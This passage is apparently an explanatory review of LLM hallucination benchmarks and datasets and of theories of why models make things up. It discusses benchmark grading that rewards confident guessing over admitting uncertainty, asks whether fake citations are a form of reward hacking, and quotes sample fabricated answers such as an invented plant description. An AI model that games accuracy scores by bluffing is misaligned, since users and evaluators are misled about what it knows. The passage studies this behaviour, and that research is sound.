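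*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a much lower figure for Carbon than the 11% in the table. The 4.2% probably belongs to Argon, whose rate Artificial Analysis puts at 4%. Voss also describes the figure as how often the model hallucinates on factual questions. That is a natural reading of the term, but the formula measures wrong answers as a share of only the questions that the model did not get right. Argon gave wrong answers to 4% of those questions, or about 2% of all the questions in the set.

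For less cautious models, the same misreading makes the results look much worse than they are. Claude Opus 5.5 has a hallucination rate of 50%, but it gets only about one in six questions wrong. Among its clearly right or clearly wrong answers, about one in five is wrong.

Even specialist publications can get the denominator wrong. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which is impossible under that definition because the two would add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. The model was therefore wrong on about 40% of all questions, which fits the index of 13 that the article reports.

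A model can also have a low hallucination rate while knowing very little. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters judging by its name, as having the lowest rate of any model, at 1%. Its rate was low because nearly all of its replies that weren't correct were abstentions or partial answers. In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy twice as much weight as the hallucination rate, so a model gains relatively little from abstaining.

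The rate can also change a lot when the questions change. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15% on the original set. On version 1.1, Argon's accuracy was similar, at 48%, but its hallucination rate was only 4%. The repairs to faulty questions may have contributed, because a model that rarely guesses makes few real errors, so a handful of wrong reference answers can account for a large share of the errors counted against it. But GPT-6 Astra's rate barely moved, from 51% to 50%, so it is hard to be confident in this explanation. In any case, a ten-point difference between two models tested on different versions may be weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

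### The same answers under another denominator

Meta's *HalluLens* benchmark includes three tasks in which models have no source text. The first, PreciseWikiQA, has 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues sort pages into ten groups by how central they are in Wikipedia's network of links, a rough guide to how often their content appears in training data, and pick 500 pages from each group. A language model writes a question from one section of each page, then answers it from the same section in a separate step. The researchers checked a sample of these reference answers and found that about 97% were correct.

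Bang and colleagues assume that the models have trained on Wikipedia, so they count an abstention here as a "false refusal", a failure to supply something the model should have learned. AA-Omniscience treats abstentions as neutral. *HalluLens* calculates its hallucination rate by dividing wrong answers by attempted answers, while AA-Omniscience defines the rate differently. Both rates can be calculated from the same replies using the published results.

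| Model | Refused | Right | Wrong | Wrong ÷ attempted (*HalluLens*) | Wrong ÷ not right (AA-Omniscience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 53% | 43% | 45% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57% | 32% | 12% | 27% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 9% | 8% | 48% | 9% |

GPT-4o looks slightly better than the small Llama model under one definition and about ten times worse under the other. Both definitions are valid. The first is more useful for deciding whether to believe a given answer, while the second shows whether a model declines to answer when it can't answer correctly. Publishing the shares of right, wrong and refused answers alongside any hallucination rate would be safer.

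### Long answers and invented names

The second task, LongWiki, asks for answers of at least a paragraph. One of its 250 prompts is about the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. A long answer can be partly right, so a language model breaks it into claims and checks each one against passages from Wikipedia. A sentence about the flag of the Empress of Japan, for instance, becomes separate claims about the flag's chrysanthemum design, white background and square shape.

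Precision is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. GPT-4o reached 71%, while Mistral-Nemo, a much smaller model, reached 38%. A model could raise its precision by writing only one safe sentence, so Bang and colleagues also measure how many supported claims it produces, against a target of 32. The prompts come only from the more central half of the pages, because models would otherwise refuse to answer too often for the test to be informative.

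For the third task, NonExistentRefusal, the researchers ask about things that don't exist. They don't need a reference answer, because any specific information about an invented thing is made up. Asking about invented things also removes most of the doubt about whether the model had a chance to learn the fact in training.

Invented names for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines are made by swapping words between real names, which produces species such as *Penapis lusitanica*, and are then checked against a database. For businesses, events and products, language models invent the names, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and a web search is run to confirm that nothing turns up. Because models often recognise names they invented, two models propose names and a third combines them.

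The score is the false acceptance rate, which is the share of replies that treat the invented thing as real.

| Model | Invented species and medicines | Invented businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 11% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 78% |

All 13 models did worse on the species and medicines. This makes some sense because a Latin name built from real parts looks like thousands of obscure genuine ones, while most people would expect a chatbot not to know a particular bookshop.

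One of the Claude models falsely described "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then cautiously added that this was about all it could confidently provide.

A model can have a low false acceptance rate without being able to tell real things from invented ones. Google's Gemma models declined to discuss any of the invented medicines, but they also decline to discuss real ones. Llama-3.1-8B did well on this task, but it refused 83% of the answerable questions in PreciseWikiQA, so its result seems to reflect mostly a general tendency to refuse. Judging whether a model can recognize the limits of its knowledge requires both its false acceptance rate and its refusal rate on answerable questions.

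### Keeping the answers out of training data

Once a question set is on the web, developers may train on it, even by accident. The resulting model can then repeat the answers without being more reliable on other questions. Bang and colleagues think this has happened to TruthfulQA, an older test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

The researchers' solution is to generate new questions for each evaluation, which means that two models tested a month apart would answer different questions. To keep the versions comparable, they draw the same number of pages from each level of difficulty every time. Over three runs of PreciseWikiQA, scores varied by about one percentage point on average and the ranking of models stayed the same. Developers could still train more heavily on Wikipedia, but a model that improved that way would at least have learned the facts.

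Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private instead. It published only a tenth of the original AA-Omniscience questions, then dropped these from version 1.1 and released a new sample. At launch, 86 models scored nearly the same on the new public questions as on the private ones, with a correlation of 0.991. If some models later do much better on the public questions, this will suggest that those models were trained on them. But outsiders can't check most of the questions for mistakes, and mistakes were one of the main reasons for replacing both SimpleQA and the first version of AA-Omniscience.

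### What happens when builders keep the hard questions

Suppose people ask a chatbot 10,000 questions and it gets 200 of them (2%) wrong. A benchmark builder keeps only the questions that at least one of several models got wrong. This leaves 400 questions, including all 200 that the chatbot got wrong, so its error rate on the benchmark is 50%.

The 50% is correct for those 400 questions, but a reader can't convert it back into 2% without knowing that the builder discarded 9,600 others. For AA-Omniscience, even knowing the number of discarded questions wouldn't be enough, because the original pool came from professional and academic sources, not from users. *HalluLens* doesn't select questions that models got wrong, but it gives the most obscure tenth of its pages as much weight as the most central tenth, and people presumably ask about the central ones much more often. None of these sets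 can therefore show how often users encounter errors.

These question sets are better for ranking models, since every model answers the same questions or equally difficult ones. With 3,000 questions, the standard error of a model's accuracy is at most about one percentage point. Carbon's ten-point lead over Argon is therefore very unlikely to be luck, and Carbon can almost certainly recall more facts of the kind that AA-Omniscience tests.

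The choice of questions can still affect the ranking. SimpleQA's question writers looked for mistakes by OpenAI's models, so the set probably tests more gaps in those models' knowledge than in their competitors'. A rival model that knew just as much, but different things, would have an advantage. AA-Omniscience reduces this problem by testing questions on models from many laboratories.

Rankings depend on the subject too. When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, but GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 in health and science. A different mix of topics would have changed the overall order.

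Question difficulty can also change how models compare. In PreciseWikiQA, GPT-4o and Claude-3-Sonnet had higher error rates on the questions they attempted when the pages were obscure, while Llama-3.1-405B's error rate stayed roughly constant. A harder question set would therefore make Llama look better relative to the other two. Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that the models they class as more or less reliable may not keep those positions on questions of a different difficulty.

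## How retrieval-grounded datasets are built

In a retrieval-grounded dataset, the model reads a source text before answering, and annotators check its answer against that text. They don't need to find out whether the answer is true of the world, but they must read everything the model read, which can take much longer than looking up a date. PsiloQA, by contrast, withheld the source text from the models that answered.

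### The texts and models in RAGTruth

Niu and colleagues did not run any searches for *RAGTruth*. They took texts from existing collections and set three tasks.

| Task | What the model reads | Prompts | Answers with a marked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | A question and three passages from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search questions and results | 989 | 29% |
| Business descriptions | A restaurant or bar's record on the review site Yelp, with up to three customer reviews | 1,033 | 69% |
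| News summaries | One article, from CNN, the *Daily Mail* or a news platform | 943 | 30% |

Only the question-answering task resembles RAG in the usual sense, because the model receives several passages that a search engine found for the question. In the other two tasks, the model is simply given the text it has to write about.

Six models each answered every prompt, producing 17,790 answers in total. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Mistral-7B, and the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. The prompts asked for a proper answer, so the errors occurred naturally.

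The error rate for business descriptions is high partly because of how Niu and colleagues treat missing data. A Yelp record lists features such as WiFi as true, false or null, where null means unknown. Models often wrote that a place lacked a feature when the field was null, and Niu and colleagues count this as an error. These errors make up 59% of those they marked in GPT-4's business descriptions. They tagged them separately, so anyone who disagrees with counting them can leave them out.

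### How people marked the errors

The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field. They saw the source text and all six answers on one page, highlighted the words that were wrong, and assigned each span to one of four types. The examples are from Niu and colleagues.

| Type | In the source | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of the 500 injured people went to Kathmandu by road | The team airlifted them |
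| Subtle conflict | The restaurant is always crowded | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | A reviewer praises the happy hour | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

Telling evident hallucinations from subtle ones is a matter of judgement. The invented hours count as subtle, but they could easily mislead a customer more than the claim about delivery would. Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in question answering.

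Two annotators labelled each answer independently, and a third person reviewed it if their labels differed considerably. The two annotators agreed on whether an answer contained an error 91.8% of the time. About 43% of answers contain a marked error, so two people who each flagged 43% of answers at random would agree about 51% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.83, which is strong. Agreement on the spans was lower, at 78.8%, which is unsurprising because the annotators who checked PsiloQA's labels also often marked different words.

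### Errors that both annotators missed

High agreement between annotators doesn't show that the labels are complete, because two annotators can overlook the same error. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round of labelling for 408 of *RAGTruth*'s answers, published as RAGTruth++. The relabelling raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865.

A tenfold increase is probably not typical of the whole dataset. The original annotators marked about 0.21 spans per answer in this subset, roughly half the average for question answering and summaries, so there was more room for an increase. Yu and colleagues then rechecked nearly the whole test set of 2,675 answers. Two of the researchers reviewed each of the 1,546 answers where a language model's judgment differed from the original label. The revised labels contain 1.68 times as many cases of hallucination as the originals.

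Language models would have raised the number further if nobody had reviewed their verdicts. *RAGTruth*'s annotators found no errors in 176 of the answers used in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), but three judge models flagged 74%, 78% and 98% of them. The paper doesn't establish who was right. *LEMON* (2026) used a Qwen model to label new answers to *RAGTruth*'s prompts, and an audit of 90 answers found that the model flagged too much far more often than it missed a hallucination. The 98% figure therefore probably reflects over-flagging by the judge more than errors the annotators missed.

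Still, people made the final decisions in Yu and colleagues' review, so the original labels very likely miss many real errors. If so, the error rates in the table above are too low, and a detector that finds one of the missed errors loses points for a false alarm. The review should be read with some caution because Yu and colleagues also built a detector and tested it on their new labels. It would be useful for a team with no detector of its own to repeat the review.

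### Old answers in current use

All six models in *RAGTruth* date from 2023, and the weaker ones made most of the errors. In question answering, annotators marked errors in 48 of GPT-4's 989 answers, against 510 for the smallest Llama 2. Across all tasks, OpenAI's two models wrote a third of the answers but only 11% of the faulty ones. A detector trained on *RAGTruth* therefore learns mostly from the errors of Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. As with PsiloQA, current models' errors may differ from those in the dataset.

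*RAGTruth* is still a standard training and test set. Researchers usually train on 15,090 answers and test on the other 2,700, the split given in *LUMINA* (2025). In *CORTEX* (June 2026), Furumai, Haruta and colleagues trained and tested a detector on the question-answering part of *RAGTruth*. They wrote that, as far as they knew, no other public RAG benchmark had human labels fine enough to test detectors token by token. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used *RAGTruth* in September 2026, and *LEMON* kept its original answers and labels in October.

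Researchers have added answers from newer models, such as Llama 3 8B in *LUMINA* and three Mistral and Qwen models in *LEMON*. These models are also small, and a language model labelled the answers in *LEMON*, so the additions update the dataset only slightly.

### TRIVIA+ and its seven properties

Chen and colleagues, from Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, presented TRIVIA+ at ACL, a language technology conference, in July 2026. They began by listing what a good detection dataset should have:

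- natural errors rather than induced ones
- test labels that people have verified
- long source texts
- training labels that contain realistic mistakes
- both contradictions and unsupported additions
- answers from several models
- questions from several domains

Fourth, TRIVIA+ includes four flawed sets of labels alongside the good ones. Developers often train detectors on cheap labels, such as those from a language model, and the flawed sets let them measure how much the mistakes matter. One set is from a language model that was right about 75% of the time, two are based on annotators' dissenting votes, and one has labels flipped at random.

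None of the 23 earlier datasets that Chen and colleagues reviewed had all seven properties. TRIVIA+ has all seven, but this is weak evidence that it is better, because the same people wrote the list and built the dataset. They acknowledge that the list could include other properties, such as fine-grained labels. *RAGTruth* would do better on label detail, since its labels mark words, while those in TRIVIA+ mark whole sentences.

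The questions and texts come from five existing datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO, CovidQA and DROP. The median text has about 2,800 characters, and the longest has 94,000. The longest text in *RAGTruth*'s question-answering part is about as long as the median text here.

### Filtering for likely errors

Most answers from a good model are correct, so labelling a random sample would waste much of the annotators' time. Chen and colleagues first put the questions to a large commercial model from 2024, which they can't name for legal reasons. They compared its answers with the reference answers using ROUGE, a measure of how many words two texts share, and kept only questions whose answers scored below 0.1, where 1 is a perfect match. Two open models, Gemma-7B and Mixtral 8x7B, then answered the same questions.

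Low overlap was a weak sign of error. All the commercial model's answers had passed the filter, but annotators judged only 18% of them unfaithful, compared with 41% for Gemma and 43% for Mixtral. One likely reason is that a correct answer in a full sentence shares few words with a reference answer of one or two words.

The filter also removes some useful errors. If a model copies a long reference answer but changes one date, the overlap is high and the filter drops the question. Chen and colleagues recognise this risk, but they found that detectors did about equally well on answers with scores below 0.01 and on those between 0.01 and 0.1, and took this to mean that the filter doesn't favour easy errors. Both groups are below the cut-off, however, so the comparison can't show what the filter removed.

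The finished TRIVIA+ dataset has 3,224 answers, of which 1,123 (35%) are unfaithful. About 60% of the unfaithful answers are to questions from DROP, which require reasoning over a paragraph, such as counting or arithmetic. Half of the answers to DROP questions are unfaithful, compared with 14% for CovidQA. A detector that does well on TRIVIA+ may therefore be good at catching arithmetic errors, which matters less for a product that mostly looks up facts.

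### Why annotators were right only 77% of the time

Chen and colleagues had 18 annotators give each sentence of an answer one of four labels. A sentence is "Supported" if the text backs it, "Contradicted" if the text conflicts with it, "Not Mentioned" if the text does neither, and "Supplementary" if the sentence makes no claim relevant to the question. The answer takes the strictest label given to any of its sentences, so one unsupported sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful.

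After two rounds of training, individual annotators were correct about 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect the errors came from the length of the texts. This is plausible because an annotator can confirm that a claim is supported by finding one matching passage, but has to read the entire text to be sure it never mentions the claim. The longest text would take about an hour to read.

The results by length fit this explanation but don't prove it. Annotators found errors in 40% of the answers based on texts under 1,000 characters and in 28% of those based on texts over 5,000. They may have missed more errors in the longer texts, but the mix of questions probably also differs between short and long texts.

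Some short cases are hard too, so length can't be the whole explanation. In one training example, the question is which team won a water polo match. The answer says the US team scored on three of its five extra-player shots, but the article breaks off after "scoring on 3". The correct label is "Not Mentioned", because the article doesn't give the number of attempts. Annotators also had to decide which inferences to allow. If an article says a company will pick, pack and ship products, the claim that it handles "fulfillment logistics" counts as supported.

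Combining votes helps. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes were independent and there were only two possible labels, the figure would be

0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) ≈ 0.92

With four labels, the figure would be even higher, because two annotators who are both wrong can choose different wrong labels. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that annotators tended to make the same mistakes, and extra votes do little to correct shared mistakes.

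For about a third of the data, two annotators labelled each sample, two more joined if the first two disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority. Chen and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's error rate from the pattern of votes, dropped the weaker annotators, and had three people label each remaining sample. Where there were three independent votes, kappa was 0.46, well below the rough figure of 0.83 for *RAGTruth*. Lower agreement doesn't necessarily make the final labels worse, since *RAGTruth*'s annotators agreed well and still missed many errors.

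### A dataset about one car manual

*RAGTruth* and TRIVIA+ both use texts that others had already collected. Sadat, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran the searches themselves to build *DELUCIONQA*. The researchers, mostly at the engineering company Bosch, wanted a subject where a wrong answer could damage a car or endanger someone, so they chose the manual for the 2023 Jeep Gladiator.

A language model wrote candidate questions from the manual. The researchers removed unrealistic ones, reworded others and added some that were missing, which left 913 questions. They then searched the manual in four ways and gave each result to GPT-3.5. After they dropped samples with very long search results, 2,038 answers remained. Crowd workers marked each sentence as supported, conflicted or neither, and 738 of the answers (36%) had at least one unsupported sentence.

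One question was how to activate the car's voice recognition. The model suggested saying "Hey UConnect" or "Hey Chrysler", commands that Sadat and colleagues say do not exist. They think the model probably produced them because phrases like "Hey Google" are common in training data.

The share of faulty answers ranged from 23% to 46% across search methods, but the researchers also used different prompts with them, so the prompts may explain some of the gap. The dataset uses only one manual and one model, which is too narrow to show how well a detector would work elsewhere. It is more useful as a template for a company that wants to test a similar product on its own documents.

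### Three ways to alter a passage

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) uses texts that a language model altered or wrote, because ordinary search results mix several problems together. It is a set of about 4,900 questions in three settings, not a detection dataset.

| Setting | Change to the text | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | The evidence for the answer is missing | The question is about commuting in Dallas in 2009, but the text has figures only for 2015 | "unknown" |
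| Inconsistent | A second document supports a different answer | The tiger in *Life of Pi* is Richard Parker in one document and William Shakespeare in the other | "conflict" |
| Counterfactual | Invented evidence supports a false answer | The question is why a branch floats, and the text describes wood as magnetic | "Wood is magnetic" |

The unanswerable setting tests only whether a model abstains when the text doesn't contain the answer. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, answered 76% of the questions correctly with the original texts, but gave the expected "unknown" only 7% of the time when the evidence was removed. It could evidently read the passages, but failed to detect or report that the evidence was missing.

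The inconsistent setting tests whether a model reports a disagreement between sources. Most models did about as well with the altered document alone as with the original alone, so difficulty reading the altered document doesn't explain the low scores when models were given both.

In the counterfactual setting, the text contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these science questions correctly without the text, but when given the misleading text, it gave the false answer the text supported only 47.5% of the time. People who used the text scored 95% on a sample. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

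A second language model checked that each new text supported the expected answer and no other. Crowd workers then checked the unanswerable and inconsistent texts. A word match was enough for the counterfactual texts because their questions were multiple choice.

Controlling the texts makes the test less realistic. A real search rarely returns several paragraphs of invented evidence that wood is magnetic. The prompts also tell models when to reply "unknown" or "conflict", which few users would do. These instructions can lower accuracy. When Ming and colleagues added the instruction about conflicts to prompts with normal texts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy fell from 90% to 85%.

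### When the two labelling rules disagree

Annotators of grounded datasets assume the supplied text is correct, so their labels record faithfulness errors, while no-context datasets are meant to record factuality errors.

Chen and colleagues give an example from TRIVIA+ in which the rules lead to opposite verdicts. The question is when the Battle of Gettysburg took place. The text gives the dates and says the battle had the most casualties of the war, but it gives no number. The model gives the correct dates, adds that there were "over 50,000 casualties", and calls the battle a turning point. Annotators labelled the casualty sentence "Not Mentioned", which makes the whole answer unfaithful. But a fact-checker would probably find nothing wrong, because a common estimate is about 51,000.

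*FaithEval*'s magnetic wood is the reverse case.

| Answer | Judged against the supplied text | Judged against the world |
|---|---|---|
| Gettysburg had "over 50,000 casualties" | Error | Probably correct |
| A branch floats because wood is magnetic | Correct | Error |

The grounded rule makes most sense when the documents are the authority. Yu and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. The model may have learned the terms of another plan or an earlier year, so even a correct answer from memory would be partly luck. The rule is harder to defend for a question about casualties at Gettysburg, because the number doesn't depend on which article the search returned.

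It also means that a label depends on both the answer and the reference text. If the search had returned an article that gave the number of casualties, the same three sentences about Gettysburg could have been labeled fully supported. A factuality label shouldn't depend on which text the search returns.

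## Why models err without a source and why they err with one

A mathematical theory explains why models err when they answer from memory and predicts where the errors should occur. No comparable theory exists for grounded answers. Much of the evidence about them therefore comes from measurements of the internals of small open models.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. They trace such errors to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding good answers.

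### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues start from the idea that producing a true statement is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is true. They make this precise with a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test consists of true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half of plausible false ones, drawn at random. A base model gives every statement a probability, so it can take this test too. A statement passes as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They prove that

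err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes something false, err_IIV is the share of the test that it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model assigns to the statements that pass and how often those statements really occur.

The factor of 2 follows from how the test is built. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but if it passes, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. True statements can also fail the test. A calibrated model gives the failing statements the same total probability as they have in reality, but each true one can have a probability of at most 1/|E|. If there are few true statements, most of the total must therefore go to false ones.

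Suppose someone's birthday never appears in the training data. One of 365 dates is true and 364 are false. With nothing to go on, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so every date fails. The model is right about the false half of the test and wrong about the true half, which makes err_IIV 0.5. With δ at zero, the bound is

err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 ≈ 99.7%

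This is almost exactly the error rate of someone who picks a date at random. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a model can learn, so the bound allows very low error rates there.

### Facts that appear only once

To turn this into a prediction, one needs to know how many facts the training data lacks. Kalai and colleagues use an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts have turned up only once in a sample, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all, and the share of one-off facts estimates the chance that the next one will be new. For facts that follow no pattern, they prove that with at least 99% probability

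err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by N.

Say there are 100 million statements of birthdays in the training data, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 20%. For a perfectly calibrated model,

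err ≥ 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18

The paper rounds this kind of result to "at least 20%", which is reasonable for very large N. With a million statements and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum error rate would be under 8%.

The singletons matter to the bound because they indicate how many birthdays the model never saw, and those are the ones on which it has to err. The bound does not mean that models get the singletons themselves wrong, since a model could in principle memorise every birthday it saw once.

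Some of the assumptions make the bound conservative. The theory assumes that the training data contains no falsehoods and that each fact can be written in only one way, and dropping either assumption should produce more errors. It also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as it appears in training. PsiloQA breaks this assumption because it uses random Wikipedia pages, which give obscure subjects far more weight than ordinary text does.

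The theorem's most important assumption is calibration. Pretraining pushes models towards it, because a miscalibrated model could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training can undo it, as with GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it isn't calibrated in this sense. The theorem therefore explains why base models produce falsehoods, but doesn't show that every chatbot must.

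The result extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't cover questions or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes two claims in the earlier work: that calibrated models must sometimes hallucinate, and that they do so roughly as often as unseen facts come up.

Invented references are an awkward case for the later version of the theory. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that books and articles usually get many mentions, in CVs, on web pages and in other papers. Few should therefore be singletons, yet models are notorious for inventing references. This doesn't contradict the theory, which sets only a lower bound on errors. The researchers suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable way to store titles than a database. If so, rarity is only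 one cause of no-context errors.

### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

When answers are graded only as right or wrong, an answer with probability q of being correct scores q points on average and abstaining scores zero, so even a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose data, methods and models partly by such scores, which favors models that guess over models that admit uncertainty.

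Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to say so in the question. The average gain from answering is then

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if q is above t. A penalty of one point, as in AA-Omniscience, corresponds to t = 0.5. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the preprint has 2, a slip), and for t = 0.9 it is 9.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four models. They also tested a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The scores in the last three columns deduct a point for each wrong answer.

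| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the two-answer check | Score, penalty not stated | Score, penalty stated | Score, penalty stated, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check makes all four models look worse when they are judged by accuracy, which is the researchers' point about incentives. It improves all four scores when there is a stated penalty. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

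The experiment shows how grading can make a useful method look bad, but nobody trained a model under the new rules, so it doesn't measure how much of today's guessing comes from grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly notes that the preprint names both missing ability and bad incentives as causes but doesn't separate them empirically. One way to try to separate them is to compare questions about rare things with questions about invented ones, as the HalluHard benchmark does.

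### Can a model tell when it doesn't know?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account altogether. They argue that a transformer, the design behind most current language models, only continues patterns in text and has no representation of what it knows, so no reward could teach it when to abstain. As evidence, they report that false answers stopped entirely when an external program checked each claim against a structured body of facts and forced the model to abstain if the claim failed.

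That is a good argument for external checkers, but it doesn't show that incentives are useless, and the table above is evidence that they aren't. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated the penalty. Since GPT-5 was right slightly more often than it was wrong, abstaining at random would have lowered its score. So it either withheld wrong answers more often than right ones or answered more accurately for some other reason. The first is more likely, because the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose.

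According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), even a model's internal states often lack the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper cites high-confidence errors and truthfulness detectors that work poorly on new data. If this is right, better grading would remove many of the guesses a model makes when it is unsure but leave most of its confident mistakes. The negative scores at high penalties fit this view, though they could also mean that nobody has trained the models to account for penalties.

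### Facts a model lacks and facts it fails to recall

The singleton bound concerns facts absent from the training data. Models also make errors about facts they can state correctly under a different prompt. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) set out to separate these two kinds of error in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

They first gave each model a question with three worked examples and collected six answers, one made of the model's most probable words and five sampled with some randomness. They counted the fact as known if all six matched the reference answer and as missing if none did. Few questions fell in between. They then asked about the known facts again with different prompts. Some were ordinary requests for help or instructions to be truthful, and others had the model play an insecure user or a weak student.

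| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fact known (six of six correct) | 65–67% | 31–35% |
| Fact missing (none of six correct) | 29–32% | 60–64% |
| Wrong under a different prompt, as a share of known facts | 4–6% | 7–14% |

In the first test, for example, Llama named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. When prompted to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it named the Arctic fox.

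Simhi and colleagues checked the classification with steering. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal states during right and wrong answers, then added that difference to those states while the model answered. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help only if the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of the errors on known facts and 5–7% of those on missing facts. The gap suggests that the distinction is real, but the test for it is rough, since some of the "missing" facts were probably in the model.

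In this experiment, Llama made far more errors because it lacked a fact than because it failed to recall one it knew. It knew the facts for 66% of TriviaQA questions but, with truthful prompts, still answered 5.3% of those incorrectly, or about 3.5% of all questions. It lacked the fact for another 30.6%. If it answered all of those incorrectly, only about one error in ten was a failure of recall. A no-context dataset that records a single wrong answer can't distinguish these two kinds of error, so most such datasets mix them.

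Different models also tend to err on different known facts. When two models both knew a set of facts, the subsets they got wrong had an intersection over union of only 0.09 to 0.16. Confidence does not reliably identify these errors, because models made 9% to 43% of them with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Simhi and colleagues provoked the errors by changing prompts, and they warn that errors in ordinary use may have other causes.

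Larger models change the balance between errors on facts a model hasn't stored and errors on facts it has stored but can't recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and having it complete the sentence or answer a question. They checked whether the model could recall the fact by asking about it without the article. For example, Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model might be able to say where Oasis first played but not name the band that first played there.

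GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, the frontier models failed to recall 25–33%. This second figure overstates failures on everyday questions, because a fact counted as recalled only if the model could usually answer all four questions about it, including two in the reverse direction. When models reasoned first, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly.

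Frontier models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, with a gap of a few percentage points, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. Errors are still concentrated among rare facts, but in the best models the usual reason seems to be that the model has trouble recalling a fact it has stored. PsiloQA's small answering models probably lacked many of the facts outright. If the dataset were rebuilt with 2026 models, its errors might therefore have a different mix of causes, even with the same questions and labels. Calderon and colleagues chose facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training, so models may have stored a smaller share of facts from less prominent sources.

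### How a model weighs a passage against its memory

When the prompt contains passages, a model can draw on both the passages and what it learned in training. The two can disagree, and models don't always follow the passages. GPT-4o, for example, followed the text less than half the time on *FaithEval*'s altered science texts.

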